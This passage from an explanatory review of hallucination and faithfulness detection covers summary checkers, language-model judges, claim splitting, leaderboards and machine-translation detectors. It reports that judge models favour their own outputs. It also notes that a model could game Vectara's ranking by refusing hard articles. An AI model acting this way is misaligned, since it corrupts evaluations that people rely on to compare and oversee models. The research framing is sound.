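MiniCheck matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost and was the most accurate of the small checkers on both averages. AlignScore scored 52.4% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, barely above chance, which lowered its average. Tang and colleagues had found that checkers need a higher threshold on these summaries than on BBC ones, so with a fixed threshold AlignScore may have missed too many errors. The trained version of SummaC scored 62.1% across all ten collections, below the simple version, although it had done better when each dataset had its own threshold.

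### Newer summarisers and scattered evidence

Checkers score lower on newer summaries mainly because the remaining errors are harder to see. Older systems repeated themselves and produced sentences that plainly didn't fit the article, while newer ones are more likely to get everything right except one detail or one connection between facts. Tang and colleagues also cite a finding that existing checkers couldn't reliably detect errors in GPT-3's summaries, which differed from those used to develop and test the checkers.

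A different problem arises when the evidence for a summary sentence is spread over several source sentences. "Anna Novak's bank is buying Alpine Credit" is a faithful summary of the invented article, but no single source sentence entails it. One says that Danube Bank is buying Alpine Credit, and another says that Novak runs Danube Bank. SummaC compares the summary sentence with each of them separately, so both scores may be low. Comparing the summary sentence with both together solves the problem if they are next to each other in the article.

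Pairing neighbouring source sentences raised the score of the trained version of SummaC only from 74.4% to 74.7%. Either few summary sentences in the benchmark needed two neighbouring sentences, or the classifier couldn't combine them. AlignScore's longer passages should help with facts that are a few sentences apart. But facts at the beginning and end of a long report will be in different passages, and neither passage alone will support a summary sentence that combines them.

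*TRUE* found that its three best methods became less accurate when the source was longer than about 200 words. This may be partly because the longer and shorter sources probably came from different kinds of task. The two methods that read the whole source still had areas under the ROC curve above 0.825 on texts of more than 500 words. LLM-AggreFact provides little evidence about how well checkers combine information from widely separated parts of a source, since its developers note that none of its collections requires this.

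### Where the small checkers stand now

The 2024 comparison with GPT-4, including on price, is out of date. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor with 7 billion parameters, took first place on the benchmark's public ranking, ahead of models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Its maker, Bespoke Labs, reports a score of 77.4% and a response time of about a fifth of a second on one graphics processor in *Bespoke MiniCheck*. Wrong or ambiguous human labels must account for some of the missing 22.6 points.

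More recent figures suggest that the best large models have moved ahead. Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum* (2026), a page on a benchmark-tracking website, lists macro-F1 scores from January 2026 on summaries of broadcast interviews. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported sentences.

| Model | Type | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 85.4 |
| o3 | General | 82.9 |
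| InFi-Checker-Qwen | Specialised | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | General | 80.2 |
| FactCG | Specialised | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 77.7 |
| AlignScore | Specialised | 75.8 |
| MiniCheck | Specialised | 74.3 |

These results come from a single collection, so differences of a point or two mean little. MiniCheck is 11 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the newer specialised checkers are about level with GPT-5. The general models in the list now have stronger successors, so the gap may be wider.

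Small checkers are still useful for checking very large numbers of summaries at low cost. Since 2023, the company Vectara has used its own detection model, HHEM, to rank language models by how often they hallucinate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe this ranking in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* and report that the limitations of current detectors prompted further work. For a single important document, the cost of a stronger model is seldom a reason to rely on a small one.

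## Language models as judges of faithfulness

A general language model can check a summary against its source without special training. The user gives the model, called a language-model judge, both texts and instructions for deciding whether the source supports the summary. In the simplest approach, the model gives one verdict on the whole summary. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), for example, includes a prompt for scoring, from 1 to 5, how well the source supports the summary.

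If a whole summary gets a single score of 3, an editor can't tell which sentence to fix. Many checkers therefore split the summary into single claims and judge each one against the source.

### Splitting a summary into claims

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split each sentence into claims that state one fact each.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Drop text that nobody could check. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that counting examples and hypothetical statements as claims can lower a score unfairly, and the prompt in *TriQua* (2026) also excludes phrases such as "Here is the summary".
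4. Ask the judge whether the source supports each remaining claim.
5. Report the share of claims that the judge accepts.

If $v_i$ is 1 when the judge accepts claim $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score for $n$ claims is

$$\text{supported share} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{n}.$$

In the invented bank article, Anna Novak, who runs Danube Bank, announced in Vienna that the bank would buy Alpine Credit. Regulators will rule on the purchase in June. Suppose the summary is "Anna Novak announced in Vienna that Danube Bank is buying Alpine Credit. She runs the bank, and regulators have approved the purchase."

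| Claim after splitting | Claim after rewriting | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Novak announced the purchase in Vienna | Anna Novak announced Danube Bank's purchase of Alpine Credit in Vienna | Yes |
| Danube Bank is buying Alpine Credit | No change | Yes |
| She runs the bank | Anna Novak runs Danube Bank | Yes |
| Regulators have approved the purchase | Regulators have approved Danube Bank's purchase of Alpine Credit | No |

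The supported share is 0.75, and the last row shows the editor what to correct.

Rewriting can create an error. If the program replaced "the bank" with "Alpine Credit", the third claim would become false and a correct sentence would lose a point. Rewriting can also hide an error. "Danube Bank is buying Alpine Credit. Its head, Anna Novak, announced the purchase" could lead some readers to think that Novak runs Alpine Credit. A program that has access to the article while rewriting will probably use the reading that the article supports, so the judge receives a claim without the ambiguity.

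Splitting a sentence into separate claims hides false connections between true facts. "Novak announced the purchase in Vienna because regulators will rule on it in June" becomes one claim about the announcement and another about the ruling. The article supports both, so the check misses the invented reason. Splitting too little also causes mistakes. In an analysis of misclassified claims, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model repeatedly treated statements with several parts as single units and accepted them on partial evidence.

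Researchers don't agree on how much a single claim should contain. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact about an individual or a relationship between individuals, but says the definition has long been contentious. According to an earlier comparison cited in *Molecular Facts* (2024), one splitting method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another 32.9. The sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" can be treated as one claim or split into three, about the medal, the event and the date. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 0 as one claim and 0.67 as three. The shares of claims that the source supports are therefore comparable only if the same program split the texts into claims.

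A checker can instead fail the whole summary if the judge rejects a single claim, but one wrong rejection then fails a faithful summary. *Averaging Bias* had an annotator label 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of them, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. Even a judge that wrongly rejects only 5% of supported claims would pass a faithful summary with 20 claims 36% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

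Tamber and colleagues compared the two approaches on four collections of summaries with human labels. The table gives the average balanced accuracy. The two whole-summary columns show results from different prompts.

| Judge | Split into claims | Whole summary, first prompt | Whole summary, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
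| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |

Splitting helped the smallest of these models a great deal and slightly hurt the other three. The instructions also differed between the columns, so splitting may not account for all of the difference. The models are old, but the pattern makes sense, since a strong model can check each claim in an unsplit summary while still seeing how the claims fit together. Splitting can still help a strong judge locate the error, even if the overall verdict gets no better.

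### How well judges agree with people on hard cases

FaithBench contains 75 articles with ten summaries each, written by language models from 2024 and earlier. Its developers chose articles for which automatic detectors disagreed most often about the summaries. Annotators labelled each hallucination "unwanted", "benign" (true but absent from the article) or "questionable". Tamber and colleagues report that even the best detectors were about 50% accurate in the original tests. When Tamber's team left out the benign and questionable cases, the best judge, o3-mini, reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. These figures are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary summaries, because the developers selected the articles for their difficulty.

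Tamber and colleagues then developed FaithJudge, which adds other summaries of the same article to the judge's prompt, along with the errors that people found in them. With nine such summaries, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. It also flagged 34 of the 84 benign cases, in which the added information was true.

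The examples probably help because summarisers tend to make the same mistakes on the same article. Somebody first has to annotate several summaries of each article, so FaithJudge is good for comparing summarisers on a fixed set of articles but can't help an editor check a summary of a new article.

Newer models do fairly well on short texts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn small sets of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. The researchers and several judge models then rated the results for faithfulness from 1 to 5. On 108 texts not used to develop the judges' prompt, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each matched the researchers' score exactly about 70% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview did so only 48% of the time, although the researchers had tuned the prompt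 with that model.

A newer model's labels aren't always closer to those people give. *EJAI* (2026) describes a system that uses retrieved documents to discuss data centres and environmental justice. Researchers working in pairs labelled 185 of the system's claims, and GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra labelled the same claims.

| Judge | Claims flagged as unsupported | Agreement with the researchers |
|---|---|---|
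| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 90.0% |
| Researchers | 9.5% | 88.6% (with each other) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 85.1% |

The agreement figures can't show which model is better at finding errors, even though they make GPT-4o look like the better judge. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with 90.5% of the researchers' labels. GPT-6 Astra may have been too strict, or it may have found some errors that the researchers missed, as people often do. Reporting both models' results, as the project does, is sensible because their estimates of the error rate differ more than threefold.

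Language model judges can agree perfectly with people on easier material. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), five people labelled 100 outputs as faithful or unfaithful, and their majority verdict matched that of a much older judge, Qwen-2.5 32B, every time. The researchers had placed a particular claim in each source document and told the annotators what it was, so the annotators knew where to look and avoided much of the work of checking an ordinary summary.

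### Public rankings

Rankings of language models by hallucination rate need automatic judges, because people can't read thousands of new summaries each time a company releases a model. The best-known ranking, Vectara's, originally used about 1,000 mostly short articles. Vectara has since replaced them with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance.

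Vectara asks each model to summarise an article using only the information in it, in at most 20% of the article's length. Vectara's detector, HHEM, scores the summary between 0 and 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

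When the new version started, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model on most tasks, had a rate of 13.6%, and the rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces figures from May 2026, including 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.8% for Kimi K2.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

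With 7,700 articles, random variation in which articles were chosen moves a 10% hallucination rate by only about 0.7 percentage points either way. Errors by the detector are likely to matter more. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 5% of their summaries, and the detector catches 70% of these. If it also wrongly flags 6% of one model's good summaries and 7% of the other's, the published rates will be 9.2% and 10.2%. The detector could wrongly flag one model more often just because that model rewords the article more freely. The gaps between the published rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 are smaller than the gap in this example.

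Outsiders don't know HHEM's error rates on the new articles. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* notes that the articles are private and that the version of HHEM used for the ranking may perform differently from the one Vectara has released. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, compared the original ranking with human labels for the ten models in FaithBench. The ranking put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, while a random ranking would get an average of 22.5 wrong. FaithJudge got six wrong, but it had the advantage of human labels for the same articles.

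FaithJudge now has its own ranking. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the rates on the poster fit a total of 511 responses, which would make this gap two responses.

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding covers a wider range of tasks. Models must summarize a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens, rewrite it or answer questions about it, using only the document itself. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version had 1,719 examples and a panel of three judges, and Gemini 2.0 Flash led the initial results with 83.6%.

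*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that keeps the prompts but uses new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge rejects a response if any claim that needs support lacks it, and the two judges' scores are averaged. The judges also disqualify responses that avoid the user's request, even if they are faithful. One such response described the Great Depression as "a difficult time in history with many causes and effects" when the user had asked for its main causes.

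To choose the judges, the developers compared several models with human ratings of 320 responses. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses passed | 252 | 245 | 205 |
| Unfaithful responses caught | 68 | 33 | 46 |
| Faithful responses wrongly rejected | – | 42 | 69 |

GPT-5 caught about two thirds of the unfaithful responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash about half. More than half of each judge's rejections were false alarms.

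Such errors also shrink the differences between models. Let $t$ be the true share of faithful responses, $a$ the share of faithful responses that the judges pass, and $b$ the share of unfaithful responses that they pass. Before disqualifications, the published score will be

$$\text{score} = ta + (1-t)b = b + (a-b)t.$$

Averaged over the two judges, $a$ was about 0.78 and $b$ about 0.42 in this test. At those rates, a true difference of ten points between two models would appear as 3.6 points. A small gap in the ranking could therefore reflect a larger real one, but only if the judges make mistakes at the same rate for every model. If the judges are a little stricter with one model's style, they can produce a gap where none exists.

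In results from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The last three are effectively tied, since the margins of error are about two points even before accounting for the judge's mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro ranked near the top here but outside the top 25 in Vectara's ranking, so a model's position depends heavily on the tasks and the judge.

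Changing the judges probably also changed the scores a great deal. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists an earlier score of 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than 15 points above its score in the second version, although both versions use the same prompts. A published rate is best read as one model's result under one judge. Large gaps, such as the one between 3.3% and 13.6%, are more likely to remain under a different judge than gaps of a point or two.

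### Summaries of novels

Summaries of long books are harder to check because the evidence for one sentence may be spread over several chapters. FABLES (2024) collects human judgements of book summaries, but the books are mostly of similar length, around 100,000 tokens, so it can't show whether judges get worse as the source gets longer.

*LongNovel*, from August 2026, tests this with 600 summaries of passages from 29 Chinese novels and of chapters from English books. The passages are about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens long, and half of the summaries at each length contain hallucinations. Some of the hallucinations are mistakes that language models made while summarising. Other models identified these mistakes, and one of those models settled disagreements.

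The researchers inserted the remaining errors on purpose. They extracted names, organisations and numbers from human-written summaries and had language models rewrite the summaries to contain one of eight kinds of error. The eight kinds were wrong entities, numbers, relationships, events, times and causes, as well as reversed logic and invented events. Two annotators then checked 204 of the test summaries, comparing each faulty version side by side with a faithful one.

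The table gives balanced accuracy at each length.

| Judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on LongNovel | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |

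*LongNovel* describes a downward trend with length, but the newest model in the table shows no decline. Each of the two longest settings has only 100 summaries, so the results there are uncertain by seven to nine points either way. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0% at both settings because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of giving a verdict.

Breaking the task into pieces gave mixed results. The researchers cut the novels into blocks of 3,500 characters and the summaries into pieces of 75 characters, matched each piece to the most relevant passages, and failed the whole summary if any piece failed. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 68% to 51%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 81% to 83%. The researchers think DeepSeek-V3's mistakes on individual pieces added up, which is expected when one failed piece fails the whole summary. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was no more reliable, raising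 Claude's score by five points at 32,000 tokens and lowering DeepSeek-V3's by five.

Training helped far more, but part of the gain may come from learning to recognise inserted errors. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 58% when trained only on errors that summarisers had actually made and 77% when trained on inserted errors as well. The test set also contains both kinds, so its results may not carry over to ordinary summaries.

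Many of the judges' mistakes were false alarms. Judges often rejected sentences that merely used different words or left out minor details, and some proposed a "correction" identical to the original. The judges also failed to connect a series of actions or conversations with a correct general description of them, and such descriptions make up most of a novel's summary.

### Judging by belief instead of by the source

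Information a language model learned in training can interfere with checking a text against its source. Kochelka and colleagues included false facts in their data. Given 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, despite instructions to keep every value unchanged. A judge that has also learned the correct year may overlook the substitution.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, measured how strongly such beliefs affect a model's answers. They identified a model's beliefs, then gave it passages that matched or contradicted them. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. When GPT-5.2 had to answer questions using only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than when the passage matched them. These contradictions had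 little effect when the task was to copy out a relevant sentence.

These tests cover how models answer questions, but the researchers noticed the same problem when they used a model to grade free-text answers, so they switched to multiple-choice questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines the problem in judges that grade answers against a supplied reference.

Even a small bias can distort a study. Kochelka and colleagues studied whether models write less faithfully when the facts they receive are false. Kimi K3 scored the texts based on false facts 0.05 points lower for faithfulness on the five-point scale. But on the texts that people had also rated, Kimi's scores were too high by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by only 0.16 when they were false. This difference in error is almost four times the effect found with Kimi's scores, so the effect may not exist. With DeepSeek's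 scores for the same texts, the effect was 0.18 points, which might have seemed a clear finding if the researchers had used no other judge.

Sun and colleagues report that repeating the passage in the prompt makes models rely on it more and improves their results on tasks that should be answered using only the passage. Warning a judge about false facts is less promising. When Kochelka and colleagues told DeepSeek which inputs were true, false or fictional, its agreement with people fell from 0.59 to 0.50 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, while Kimi's agreement hardly changed. The most useful precaution in that study was to compare several judges with human labels that nobody had used to tune the prompt.

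### Favouring their own summaries

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when they act as judges. Some self-preference is justified, because a model's own summary may be the better one. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) separates justified from unjustified self-preference for summaries of BBC articles, using a panel of judges from other model families as the standard. According to the paper, the bias persists even when the judge isn't told who wrote each text.

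The remedy it tests is to calculate a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preference and use it to adjust the model's activity during judging. This reversed up to 97% of the unjustified preferences, more than changing the prompt or retraining the model on preferred answers did. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. The paper tests it on choices between two summaries, so its effect on a verdict about a single claim is less certain.

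A simpler remedy is to use judges from different companies, as FACTS Grounding does. The top four models in its December 2025 results came from the same two families as its judges, which might suggest favouritism. However, belonging to a judge's family doesn't guarantee a good score. GPT-5.1 and o3 both do, yet they scored 50.0% and 36.2%, well below Claude Opus 4.5, which doesn't and scored 62.1%.

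Tamber and colleagues tested for self-preference by having three models judge the same set of systems, and none ranked itself first. o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both found the fewest hallucinations in the responses of Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini ranked o3-mini first, flagging 29 of its responses and 31 of its own. Combining the three models' verdicts sometimes improved agreement with people, but o3-mini alone did better on one set of question-answering responses. In the earlier test on FaithBench, a majority vote of four models reached 80.2%, nearly four points below o3-mini alone. Adding judges can reduce the effect of one model's bias, but weaker judges can outvote the best one when it is right.

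## Detecting hallucinated translations

Hallucinated translations range from fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the source to otherwise accurate translations with one invented detail. A bilingual reader would notice the worst ones immediately, but most people use machine translation because they can't read the source. Software therefore usually has to detect hallucinations, either by comparing meanings across the two languages or by looking for warning signs inside the translation program.

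### Kinds of hallucinated translation

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) defined three types of hallucinated translation that many later papers have adopted. Its examples come from a German-to-English program.

| Type | Meaning of the German source | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory (repetitive) | When the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" |
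| Strongly detached | Bus and underground tickets cost too much, above all in Stockholm | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm" |
| Fully detached | Move into the rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply and marvel at the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful" |

The Stockholm translation keeps only the name of the city. Guerreiro and colleagues don't count a wrong name or date as a hallucination, because such an error is still an attempt to translate that part of the sentence. They don't count omissions either.

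In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) measure a hallucination's severity by counting invented words. A word-level hallucination has one or two, a partial one has at least three, and a full one covers the whole translation except perhaps a word or two. Annotators treat a word as invented rather than mistranslated if no source word belongs to the same general category, has any connection in meaning with it, or could plausibly have led to it. In the French example about kidnapped aid workers, "soldiers" for "pirates" would probably be a mistranslation, since both are armed groups. "Somali" in "Somali pirates" corresponds to nothing in the French, so it would be a word-level hallucination.

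Language models can fail in ways that older translation programs seldom did, because translation is just one of many instructions they can be given. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore add two types of failure in which the model doesn't follow the instruction. It either leaves the text untranslated or writes in the wrong language. In one case, a model asked to translate an English message into Chinese paraphrased it in English. In another, the output was in Chinese when the user wanted Japanese. The remaining types are repetition and extraneous addition. For example, a model correctly translated "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" into Chinese, but added that the speaker bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

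Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, also count empty outputs and refusals as hallucinations. By this definition, the small model Gemma 2 2B hallucinated in 19% of its translations from English to Chinese and 42% of those from English to Arabic. Amplifying one internal feature, which seems to start the translation task, nearly halved the rate for Chinese. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) uses the term "overgeneration" instead, because language models produce several kinds of surplus text. Some of it is commentary, such as "Here is the Chinese version", which has no support in the source but does not mislead readers.

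A language-identification program can find output in the wrong language, and a text search can find some of the repetition. The harder problem is fluent text in the right language with content that the source doesn't support.

### Comparing the translation with the source

LaBSE is a model that represents sentences from many languages as vectors, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. Using it as a detector takes three steps:

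1. Convert the source into a vector $u$ and the translation into a vector $v$.
2. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

3. Flag the translation if the similarity is below a chosen threshold.

A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Among the English-to-Spanish examples in HalOmi, a correct translation of a sentence about the entertainer Larry Grayson scored 0.95. When the source text was only a timestamp, the translation program wrote a sentence about a social security bill, and that translation scored 0.09.

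LaBSE suits this task because its developers trained it to rank a sentence's real translation above several wrong ones. However, it represents the whole sentence as a single vector, so one invented detail may hardly change the similarity score.

Quality estimation models such as COMET-QE learn from human ratings to predict how good a translation is. BLASER-QE predicts how similar two sentences are in meaning, using sentence vectors that cover a very large number of languages.

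An entailment classifier trained on several languages can test whether the source entails the translation and whether the translation entails the source. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, multiply the two probabilities. Omissions lower this score too, so the method flags many translations that leave something out but invent nothing. A user who wants to find only hallucinations could try the first probability alone.

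AskQE, a method from 2025, adapts the question-based checks used for summaries. A language model writes questions about the source and answers them twice, once from the source and once from the translation after it has been translated back into the source language. Differences between the answers suggest errors. This helps people who can read only the source language, but a mistake in the back-translation looks the same as a mistake in the translation. The simplest option is to give a general language model the source and the translation and ask it whether the translation contains a hallucination.

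### Looking inside the translation program

A translation program predicts each token from the source and from the tokens it has already written. Its confidence in its own output is the average log-probability of those tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_L}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of output tokens, and $p_k$ is the probability the program gave the $k$-th token when generating it. If the program gives three tokens the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is −0.34. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the score is −1.71, which is more suspicious.

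The program calculates these probabilities anyway, so the check takes almost no extra computation. But a correct word can have a low probability because it is rare. One HalOmi source consists of the single word "Kemet.", which the program rightly left unchanged in Spanish. This translation's probability score was −2.76, worse than the −2.40 for the invented sentence about social security, although its LaBSE score was a perfect 1.00.

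Other detectors use attention weights, which determine how much the program draws on each source token at each step. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, look for abnormal patterns in these weights. They average the weights over the whole output to get the share of attention $\pi_i$ that each of the $n$ source tokens receives, then measure the distance from an even spread:

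$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\pi_i - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

The score is the share of attention that would have to move to make the spread even, a simple case of optimal transport. If five source tokens each receive 0.2, the score is 0. If the full stop receives 0.9 and the other four tokens 0.025 each, the score is 0.7, which suggests that the program largely ignored the words. Sentences that pass this test go through a second test, which compares their attention pattern with patterns from good translations of similar length and averages the four smallest distances.

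Attention may not reliably show what influenced the output. A method called ALTI+ instead traces contributions through every layer of the program. It breaks each layer's result into parts that come from individual tokens, then calculates how much of each output token comes from the source and how much from the earlier output. The average share from the source was 0.64 for the sentence about Larry Grayson and 0.23 for the one about social security.

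Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) provoked hallucinations by altering the source, studied them, and then built a small detector based on token contributions (*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*). The detector did better than quality estimation on English–Chinese and German–English test sets.

All of these methods measure how the program produced a translation, not whether the translation is right. A program can rely heavily on a source word and still mistranslate it. The methods also need access to the program's internals, which customers of a commercial service may not have.

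### Tests on German-to-English translations

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins used a standard translation program of the time to translate 1.3 million clean German sentences. There were too many translations to read, so they ran a range of detectors to choose which ones to check. For each detector, they took up to 250 of the worst-scoring translations and sampled another 250 from roughly the worst 5,000. Professional translators annotated the resulting 3,415 translations and found 2,048 correct translations, 1,073 with less serious errors and 294 hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached, 90 were strongly detached and 86 were repetitive.

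The program's own log-probability was the best detector that didn't require a human translation for comparison. COMET-QE was one of the worst. Most translations it flagged did contain errors, but it didn't score hallucinations lower than milder mistakes, perhaps because its training data included few terrible translations. Combining the two made detection worse, because also requiring a poor COMET-QE score discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability had found.

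Simple rules missed many hallucinated translations. One rule flags a translation if its most repeated four-word phrase occurs at least two more times than the most repeated phrase in the source. It caught 32 of the 86 repetitive translations and raised no false alarms. It would miss the sentence about aporia because no four-word phrase in it occurs more than twice.

The fully detached translations included only 44 different sentences, so the program evidently reused stock phrases for unrelated sources. Only four of the 44 were exact copies of English sentences in its training data, but the others contained long stretches of text that were common there.

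Dale and colleagues tested more detectors on the same translations. With the threshold set to catch 90% of fully detached translations, LaBSE had a precision of 70%, source contribution 67%, two-way entailment 60% and log-probability 31%. For all hallucinations together, LaBSE was still the best, but its precision was only 26%.

In their study of attention patterns, Guerreiro and colleagues report results separately for each type of hallucination. The table shows how many other translations each detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations of that type. CometKiwi is a later quality estimation model.

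| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.5% | 29% | 50% |
| CometKiwi | 34% | 43% | 24% |
| Log-probability | 5% | 65% | 73% |
| Attention patterns | 4% | 65% | 41% |

These programs are now outdated, but the differences between the columns make sense for newer ones too. A fully detached translation shares nothing with its source, so it is the easiest kind to detect by comparing meanings. A strongly detached one keeps part of the source, so its scores overlap with those of ordinary errors. Repeating a phrase probably doesn't change a sentence's vector much, which would explain why LaBSE did badly at detecting repetition.

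The collection includes only translations that received a poor score from at least one detector. False alarms should therefore be less frequent on ordinary text, which also includes correct translations that no detector would find suspect. Recall may also be lower, because the collection leaves out hallucinations that received no poor scores.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Earlier studies of similar programs found hallucinations in 0.2% to 2% of translations. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 translations are hallucinations, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would catch 90 hallucinations and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900 translations, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, would be correct.

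If $p$ is the share of translations that are hallucinations, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

If only 20 of 10,000 translations are hallucinations, the same detector's precision falls to about 3%. At a hallucination rate of 1%, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of sound translations if half of its flags are to be right. In the German tests, LaBSE met that standard for fully detached translations but fell far short of it for the other types.

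Running a second detector on the 585 flagged translations should help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 hallucinations and about 25 false alarms, a precision of 77%. But real detectors don't make independent mistakes. For example, LaBSE and log-probability both gave a poor score to a correct translation in HalOmi, which rendered the English exclamation "Jeez" as "Dios mío".

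How much harm a false alarm does depends on how flagged translations are handled. Paying a translator to review 585 sentences to find 90 hallucinations may or may not be worthwhile. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins instead had the program produce ten alternatives for each flagged translation, by randomly switching off parts of its network, and used COMET-QE to choose the best one. In a test on 200 flagged translations, the share of correct ones rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third. Nearly all the translations that were already correct stayed correct, so false alarms did little harm beyond using extra computing time.

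The test also shows that a model can help choose a good translation even if it is poor at recognising a terrible one. Fully detached translations are the easiest to detect, but they were the hardest to repair.

### Languages with little training data

HalOmi covers nine language pairs, each translated in both directions. Five pairs combine English with a language that, like English, has a large amount of training text (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish), and three combine it with Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba. The translation program, a small version of Meta's NLLB-200, had no direct examples of the last pair, Spanish and Yoruba, in its training data.

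Professional translators marked hallucinated and omitted words. Dale and colleagues then compared pairs of translations that differed in severity and scored each detector by the share of pairs it ranked correctly, a version of the area under the ROC curve. The best detectors scored about 0.89 for well-resourced languages and 0.79 for the others.

Several results from the German tests didn't hold for other languages. Two-way entailment, which had nearly matched LaBSE, fell close to chance in low-resource languages, probably because the classifier was trained on too little text in them. Log-probability was more stable, and on average it did better than LaBSE or source contribution. It comes from the translation program itself, which was at least trained on the language in question. BLASER-QE was the exception among detectors that compare the two texts, matching the best methods for well-resourced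 languages and beating them for the rest.

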